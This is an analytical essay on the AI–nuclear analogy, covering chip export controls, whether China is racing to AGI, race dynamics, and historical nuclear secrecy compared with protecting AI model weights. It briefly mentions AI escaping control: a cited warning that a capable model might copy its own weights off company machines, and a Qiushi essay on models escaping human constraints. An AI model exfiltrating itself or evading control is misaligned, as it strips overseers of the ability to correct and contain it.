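Controlling AI as governments have controlled the bomb requires an ingredient to control, and the usual candidate is the advanced chips that developers use to train models. Klyman and Piliero doubt most of the nuclear comparison but accept this part. Training a frontier model requires a great many chips, just as making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States and China together control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

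By one measure, chips are easier to control than bomb fuel. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. AI Frontiers mentions both companies but still concludes that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that some countries can deny to others. It cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expects Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Both weaken chip controls. Nuclear controls were also evaded, most notoriously when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but they still slowed the spread of the bomb.

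A more serious problem is that the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long treated 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Physics sets those quantities, so they hardly change. In AI, better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer chips every year, so a limit on computing that was strict when officials wrote it soon becomes loose.

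The other great difference is that a trained model can be copied for almost nothing, while each new bomb needs its own load of fuel. Sastry and colleagues, who make a detailed case for governing AI through chips, accept this. As Hatz summarizes their work, they say that publishing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Chips still matter after training, since running a million copies of a model takes far more of them than running ten. A thief with stolen weights and a small server room would have a dangerous tool but couldn't run it on an industrial scale.

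Open-weight models give some idea of how long controls can delay the spread of AI capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that these models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Two of the open models that caught up with older closed systems, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from China, the main target of American export controls. AISI warns that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If the gap stays near that size, though, companies will have a few months to repair their software before attackers have the same abilities, compared with the decades of delay under the nuclear regime.

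The comparison between chips and uranium therefore works best for the limited task of checking whether anyone is carrying out a very large training run. Hatz describes a study by Baker, who argues that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as they verified some nuclear treaties if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Panda (2026) gives similar advice in *Trust, but P(verify)* and wants the technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

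Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into limiting what countries do with AI than into limiting who has it. Their precedents include the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how ships behaved but not the ships themselves, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The pledge is a weak precedent, since American officials were accusing China of breaking it within three years. Agreements about behavior also do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model.

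### "Intelligence on tap"

If AI is a general technology, Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government will take over AI development looks less likely, even if he is right about how capable AI will become. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but the United States never put the whole field of electrical engineering under a secret government program. Armed forces usually buy from an open industrial base and keep only the final steps of making a weapon secret. Anyone can study jet engines, for instance, but that doesn't enable them to build a B-2 bomber.

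On this view, advanced AI will be "intelligence on tap," which armies and companies buy in bulk and combine with their own data, tools and procedures, so a rival who copied the model would still lack the Pentagon's plans. Aschenbrenner's own essays partly support this. He described the models of 2024 as "hobbled" and said they needed extra software around them to be useful. In his example, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of a set of programming problems, while the coding agent Devin solved between 14 and 23 percent.

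However, better models need less help from extra software and can increasingly build that software themselves. Electricity, by contrast, can't design the weapons that use it. If an AI system could do both the public early steps and the secret last ones, it would be much harder to protect a military advantage by guarding only the last steps.

Some people reply that superintelligence would be decisive however general it was. They argue, roughly, that generality would make a superintelligent system more dangerous, because its owner would get better codebreakers, weapons designers and factory managers all at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilizing advances in AI could rupture the balance of power. AI Frontiers, which doubts the nuclear comparison, concedes that superintelligence might have a binary effect.

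But a decisive advantage requires more than a very capable system. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that the winner would have to outpace rival AI systems as well as existing weapons. That would probably require AI that improves itself too quickly for methods of controlling it to keep up. Racing to build AI is therefore most dangerous in the scenario where AI most resembles the bomb.

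The winner would also have to deal with its rival's nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI might find missile submarines from tiny temperature changes or traces of their wakes, but it could also help hide them, for example by directing underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The essay predicts that the old contest between hiding and finding submarines will speed up, and that leads will be brief and hard to measure.

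Both sides can cite results from 2026. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared OpenAI's new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the challenges Irregular rated easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. (The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the ratings may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for models.) In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a successor had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which AISI had deliberately hardened, in every completed run.

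Someone who thinks AI will be decisive can point to the size of these gains and note that a general-purpose product made them. Someone who sees AI as intelligence on tap can answer that neither model in Irregular's tests solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite", and that nobody was defending AISI's network while the models attacked it. Companies can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

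The results count against any theory that separates useful AI from military AI, but they are not yet evidence of a decisive lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an earlier and easier AISI network, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. As long as several companies reach each level within months of one another, AI is better described as intelligence on tap than as a wonder weapon. That could change quickly if a system began to improve itself much faster than its competitors.

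### Hatz's defense of the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, thinks lists of differences miss how scholars use the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, then added others from their reference lists. The final selection had 43 works.

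The works fall into four areas. Some study the first years of nuclear technology, when scientists could foresee a bomb and governments had no rules for it. Others draw on Cold War strategy, including deterrence and arms races. A third group covers international institutions, and many works in it discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually with long lists of reasons why a direct copy wouldn't work. The newest area is domestic safety regulation, including how governments license nuclear plants, investigate accidents and decide who pays for the damage.

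Hatz finds three uses of the comparison that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. The comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people say precisely how a contest over AI would differ from the Cold War. It offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and the lesson can lie in how the two cases differ. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, usually by citing the 1946 plans for international control as a precedent.

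Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, worries that a single hacker or coup plotter could take control of an army of autonomous machines. Nuclear states have faced a similar problem and responded by authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one post can control, and requiring more than one person to approve an attack. Torges suggests adapting all three. These safeguards might work for military AI because it, like a nuclear arsenal, would give a few people control of overwhelming force. The argument holds even if AI doesn't resemble a warhead in general. So Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful without being close, but it still has to meet Hesse's condition.

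The selection of works also favors Hatz's conclusion. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison but didn't engage closely enough with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Those rules are reasonable for a survey of lessons, but they exclude many people who think there are no lessons to learn, so it isn't surprising that the remaining authors found the comparison useful. Hatz also repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can check which of its features mattered.

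### Does the defense cover slogans?

Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a Department of Energy post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." The post predicts success, and the analogy supports that prediction only if AI resembles the bomb project in the ways that made the project succeed. Hatz's defense hardly applies here, because the post offers neither a concept for analyzing the contest with China nor a warning.

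In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that people who are unsure of the future reach for a story from the past whose ending they already know, usually a comforting one. They talk about the Manhattan Project and much less about Hiroshima. The reassurance is more effective because nobody states it. Tooze worries that people then underestimate how new their situation is.

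Like the scholarship, slogans can make a large program seem possible. But Zaidi and Dafoe recall the plans of 1946 and then ask why those plans failed, while the Department of Energy's post announces the result.

A comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is easier to defend when it covers only the size of the possible harm. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers can dispute whether the possible harms are similar in size, but the comparison doesn't depend on AI working like a bomb or on the same remedies helping.

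The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal falls somewhere in between. It includes multiyear contracts and priority orders, which governments have used before and which could speed up the building of data centers whether or not AI is anything like a bomb. Hatz's defense can apply to borrowing those tools, but not to the Commission's promise of a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which assumes that AGI is a definite thing to acquire and that there will be a moment when the country has it.

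## Is there a rival to beat?

The case for a crash program depends on a competitor who may finish first. The physicists who pressed for an atomic bomb believed they had such a competitor, and so did the Americans who hurried to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s. Haydn Belfield, who was studying threats to human survival at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that both groups were wrong, and that anyone who expects a race to AGI should first check that a competitor exists.

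### The German bomb and the missile gap

Belfield starts with the letter to Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Einstein signed, dated August 2, 1939. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had since stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Belfield overstates the letter by calling it a call for a Manhattan Project. Einstein asked for a liaison between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium and help paying for experiments.

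Germany never scaled up its program. Belfield says Hitler decided against it in June 1942, but historians usually place the decision earlier and at a lower level of authority. According to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army reviewed the research in the winter of 1941–42, concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. Until then the Germans had made about as much progress as the Americans. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled offering more money than the scientists could use. The scientists kept working on a reactor until 1945 but never got it to sustain a chain reaction.

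Belfield's other episode is the "missile gap." The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that the United States would soon be vulnerable to a missile attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered estimates of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were making missiles "like sausages," and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

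There was a missile gap, but it was in America's favor. Belfield, following Ellsberg, says that a June 1961 intelligence estimate counted four Soviet missiles. According to the declassified estimates, analysts still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers that June, and cut the figure to between 10 and 25 only in September, when they had better satellite photographs. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four missiles ready at Plesetsk, its main base. The United States had several dozen, so Belfield's conclusion is right despite the error about the June estimate.

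### Was the fear reasonable?

In 1954 Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, but that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification. That seems fair, because in 1942 nobody in Washington had access to the German army's files, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew.

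The justification weakened as the evidence came in. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb, and that November an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg that confirmed it. The missile gap claim is harder to excuse, because Army and Navy analysts thought the Air Force's figures were much too high and Eisenhower also doubted them. Neither program stopped when its original reason disappeared. Los Alamos kept going, as Rotblat found, and the Kennedy administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the Soviets were behind.

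Belfield wants people to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they join in. The United States could not have met that standard in 1942, and if Germany had chosen to pursue a bomb in earnest, waiting for proof might have lost the war. Belfield acknowledges that governments also miss real threats. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most likely have one in mid-1953.

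Another reply applies only to AI. Germany could not have built a bomb without a large state program, so once the Allies learned there was no such program, they knew there would be no German bomb. But Chinese companies might reach AGI in the ordinary course of business, without a state program. Such a competitor is a good reason to try to stay ahead but a weaker reason for an emergency program, since American companies are already moving at commercial speed or faster.

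### China's stated aims

The Commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI offered very little evidence that China was running one. Its 2024 report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but critics found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. So nothing in the report supports Helberg's claim that China "is racing towards AGI." The claim may still be true, since the commissioners may not have looked very hard.

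China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan that set this goal also called for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, roughly $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates. That is ambitious industrial policy rather than a bid for a decisive weapon. China's main AI strategy today, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The country's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

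Other official statements do mention something like AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths" for it. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean the much less dramatic "general-purpose AI." At a Politburo study session in April 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology, told officials to master advanced chips and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges." A government could make all of these statements whether or not it was racing to AGI.

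Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public." They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way.

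The qualification about what happens in public is important because a government can hide a crash program. A German analyst who read every American newspaper and budget in 1943 would have found no sign of the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from most members of Congress. Published plans are good evidence of what Chinese officials want companies and provinces to do, but they reveal little about what a few leaders might be planning in secret.

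### China's progress

Whatever the leadership intends, Chinese companies are close behind. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), reviews the models they released over the summer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fourth of 189 models. GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, scored 84.5 percent on one test of finding software flaws, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. A single test can overstate a model's ability, and AISI still found that open-weight models were several months behind in hacking, but Zhou is right that the gap has narrowed.

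Chinese AI companies are also closer to Silicon Valley in their ambitions than their government is. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea" that AI should improve itself. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they have less reason than Aschenbrenner to think of AGI as a new atomic bomb.

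Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer compared the two countries, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry, but spread it over five years and the whole supply chain, from chips to robots.

Zhou's three leading examples are all open-weight models. A government that thought AGI would soon decide the balance of power would hardly let its best companies publish their work for Americans to use. These releases are some of the strongest evidence that China is not treating AGI the way the United States treated the atomic bomb in 1942, though that could change as soon as officials decided that a model was too valuable to publish.

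China therefore looks like a capable commercial competitor whose government wants to lead in AI. That is enough to worry Kuiken, who wants to guard against surprise, but it does not support the stronger claim that Beijing is already running its own project that the United States has to beat.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that the race to AGI is real but mostly among American companies. In other work, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a race with China for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

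As early as 2017, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. *The New Yorker* later reported that one of the officials looked into the claim and concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch." China published its national AI plan that year, but it contained no such project.

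Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes many people with a stake in the idea. Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper ad in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War," while his company, Scale AI, was selling services to the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner's investment fund has grown to more than $1.5 billion. Companies also cite the race when they oppose regulation. But some of the idea's most influential promoters wanted to deny China advanced chips partly because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

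People's motives for claiming there is a race don't show whether there is one. Szilard had no contract to win and was still mistaken about Germany, and a contractor with a great deal to gain could be right about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work is better used as a reason to ask for evidence. The officials in Altman's case asked for it and found none.

### "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

China had its own crash program, popularly known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite," which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970, while the country was very poor. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its experts in 1960. Chinese leaders have cited the program ever since as proof that the country can develop a technology that others refuse to share.

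In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged the government to treat AGI as the present-day "Two Bombs, One Satellite", speaking as a member of the national body that advises it. The Commission made a very similar proposal in Washington 20 months later. But Zhu's proposal was not a statement of government policy, and Zhu doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI.

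Official writers more often use a related phrase, the "new whole-nation system," meaning that the state concentrates its resources on a few key technologies while also using markets. Yang Jianlei, writing in the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, lists this system among China's advantages in AI because it can support long, risky research and avoid duplicated effort (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, "The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?", 2026). Yang admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and has tended to follow Western breakthroughs, but thinks outside pressure often stimulates innovation.

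The Chinese precedent is therefore about catching up under an embargo. China tested its first bomb 19 years after the United States and still considered the program a triumph. A similar AI program would aim more to ensure that nobody could cut China off from the technology than to be first. American officials might find it hard to tell such a program from one meant to be first, since both would involve a lot of public money and a push for domestic chips.

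### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

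In the essay, Qing Yuan calls for human control of AI and clear safety limits, but also for room to innovate, and doesn't propose slowing down. Qing blames "individual countries" for export controls that have damaged trust, and suggests that rivals start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. A government can fear losing control of AI and still want to lead in it, as several American companies do.

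The essay does weaken one argument for racing, that Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously and would build superintelligence recklessly if America held back. Four days after it appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though the official Chinese account of their meeting gave little detail. They had agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

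### How belief in a race can start one

Suppose two governments must each choose between racing and holding back. Each scores the outcome 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If a government thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, its expected score is 4(1 − *p*) for holding back and 3(1 − *p*) + *p* for racing, so racing is better only when *p* is above one half. Both governments would prefer that neither raced, but a speech or a leaked plan that moves one side's estimate from 40 to 60 percent is enough to start a race.

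The numbers are invented, but the order of preferences matters. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a government would do better by racing whatever it believed about its rival. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance can't solve. Aschenbrenner's argument fits this version, because he thinks winning would bring enormous and lasting advantages. Rendall and colleagues point toward the version in which racing alone is worth 3. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research and tempt developers to loosen restraints, so even the winner might lose control of what it built. They also warn that the United States might lose the race, or that fear of a sudden shift in power might lead to war.

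Each side's precautions can look to the other like preparations for a sprint. The United States restricts chip exports so that China can't overtake it. China responds by subsidizing its own chips and looking for leverage over the United States. American officials then cite that response as a reason for tighter restrictions. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that China may look for that leverage around Taiwan. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly thinks talk of a race pushes the two countries into a cycle of mistrust.

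Race talk can also weaken advocates of caution in the rival country. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three days before an AI conference opened in Shanghai. Its opening line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance." Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

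But restraint doesn't always reassure a rival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, partly because its leaders assumed the Americans were cheating. If the United States decided not to race to AGI, it would need to give China some way to verify that it wasn't racing.

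A country could also make a rival safer without trusting it. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This would work best for methods that don't also make models more capable.

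### What a Chinese sprint would look like

In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Belfield suggests watching for similar signs in AI, including leading researchers who suddenly go quiet, unusual government spending and large movements of computing power.

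Computing power is probably the most useful of these. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a national AGI project would almost certainly have to take chips from the competing companies that now use them. Alibaba and its rivals would have to delay models or ration their services, and their customers would notice. Transformer found no concerted government move to centralize computing like this.

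The case that a secret program exists would also be much stronger if the best Chinese companies all stopped releasing their weights at once and well-known researchers left them for an unnamed institute. There has been some movement toward such secrecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. But a government worried about poaching or arrests might give the same advice.

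There is more evidence of an American sprint than of a Chinese one. An official US commission has explicitly called for one, the energy secretary says the second Manhattan Project has begun, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. But Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either.

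## Can the work be kept secret?

A country that leads in AI keeps its lead only as long as its rivals can't copy the work. Secrecy had mixed results in the 1940s. Physicists kept a few important results from Germany, and the Army hid the bomb project from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that physicists in the field share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, as it was in the form Szilard then imagined, and suspected him of wanting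 to make money from the patent.

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting uranium nucleus released more than one neutron, so the number of neutrons became the sensitive fact. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

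On February 2 Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, that physicists might need to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they decided to stop. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back its paper, but once the French note appeared he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons came out. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts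 privately. Several American laboratories and two prominent British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused.

Joliot's group refused to join the pact because they believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also expected somebody to break the pact and take the credit, which would make it harder to raise money for their work on nuclear power. They doubted that so many manuscripts could stay private, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, instead attributes the refusal to one letter that an American journal had published before everyone joined the agreement.

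Secrecy worked better a year later. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to screen papers for American journals. Editors sent it papers they were unsure about, Breit circulated them among specialists, and the editors followed the specialists' advice. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful. It needed the cooperation of far fewer people than Szilard's plan because it covered only one country.

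The results physicists withheld in 1940 would have helped a bomb-maker more than most of what they had already published. Weart lists three from that spring: that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, and that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

Keeping the carbon result secret may have hurt Germany most. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German program relied instead on scarce heavy water from Norway. Publishing Fermi's measurements might have exposed the mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had already suspected impurities in the graphite, and the army thought purer material would cost too much.

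### Groves's fences and the Soviet spies

General Groves wanted each worker to know only what the job required, a practice called compartmentalization. At Oak Ridge, thousands of people ran machines without knowing that they were enriching uranium. Los Alamos stood on an isolated mesa, its residents shared a post office box in Santa Fe, and censors read their mail. But within the laboratory, Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed each other's problems. Groves disliked these meetings, but designing the bomb required people who understood more than one part of it.

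Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and committed Communist, joined the Manhattan Project with the British mission and worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had recently graduated from Harvard, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on secrets from Los Alamos.

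The Americans had accepted British assurances about Fuchs, but their own vetting could be just as bad. In August 1940 a military intelligence officer, quoted in The New York Review of Books, called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German," and advised against employing either on secret work.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. The spies told Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, which methods were worth pursuing, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. But Kurchatov's scientists had to check the intelligence for disinformation, and they still had to find uranium and build reactors. Soviet forces found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and Kurchatov reportedly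 said this saved a year, which would make the uranium almost as valuable as the spying.

### What people conclude from the leaks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues for a government AGI project, predicted in June 2024 that AI companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security. He proposed vetting staff strictly and cutting data centers off from the internet. He thought training methods needed protection even more urgently than model weights at the time, because the companies were already developing the methods for AGI but would produce its weights only later.

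According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak about as quickly as they did from the American and British bomb programs, leaving rivals close behind. This is an objection to postponing most AI safety work until just before researchers build very powerful systems. It also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's hope that a leading project could use part of its lead to work on safety, since the lead might be too short.

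Ord's inference is stronger for ideas than for the machines built from them. Moscow had a good description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 but did not test its copy until more than four years later. Four years would be plenty of time for late safety work. How close a leaked idea brings an AI rival depends on what else the rival still needs.

Szilard's record gives limited support to secrecy. Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (MIRI, 2015) checks the story that he foresaw the bomb and successfully acted to reduce the danger. Grace found that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, but that he did get many sensitive results withheld. She concludes that this probably slowed the German project "in expectation," though it may have mattered little because Germany fell behind for other reasons. In her account, Joliot's decision to publish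 led several powers to start weapons programs. So a campaign for secrecy can delay rival weapons programs, but one important researcher who refuses to take part can undo much of that delay.

Zaidi and Dafoe, as Hatz summarizes them, blame secrecy for poor deliberation and lost trust, and American policy in the 1940s includes examples of both. Soviet spies had been reporting on Western bomb research since 1941, but Harry Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. They refused in order to keep the bomb secret, though Stalin already knew about it, and gave up whatever trust an early approach might have earned.

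Secrecy hurt relations with an ally too. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, and its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later said he hadn't known about the wartime agreement to cooperate. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves and the military thought "meddling" such as Szilard's petition would endanger the project's secrecy.

A defender of wartime secrecy can fairly reply that it worked against Germany and Japan, the countries the United States was fighting. Zaidi and Dafoe's argument is most persuasive when applied to policy decisions. Officials can debate international control without knowing how an explosive lens works, just as they could debate a limit on AI without seeing anyone's training code.

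### What can leak from an AI company

Published ideas can't be made secret again. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and every major AI company could use it immediately. Companies now publish less about how they train their best models and treat those methods as trade secrets.

Researchers who change jobs take trade secrets with them, including knowledge of which experiments failed, which is valuable when each large experiment costs millions of dollars. Rivals can also work out how to do something once they know it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its training method and raw reasoning private. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and an account of the method.

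OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It is hard to prevent because OpenAI sells its models' answers to customers.

A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are easier to guard than ideas because nobody can carry them in their head, but a thief who gets them has the finished product. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A gigabit connection could send them out in a little over two hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the transfer would take more than eleven days, which gives guards a chance to notice.

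*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 kinds of attack, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable governments even when they make stealing the weights a top priority. The report recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hardening the software that connects to them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites its finding that companies may be unable to stop such governments without help from their own government.

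This supports Aschenbrenner's call for better security, but it does not require the government to run AI research. Intelligence agencies could, for example, warn companies about particular spies or test the companies' defenses. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a capable model might copy its own weights off the company's machines, a danger Groves never had to consider.

Computing hardware leaks most slowly. Smugglers move AI chips across borders, but a frontier data center needs a great many of them, along with buildings, cooling and power. A chip blueprint doesn't help much, because the machines and experience needed to make advanced chips take years to acquire.

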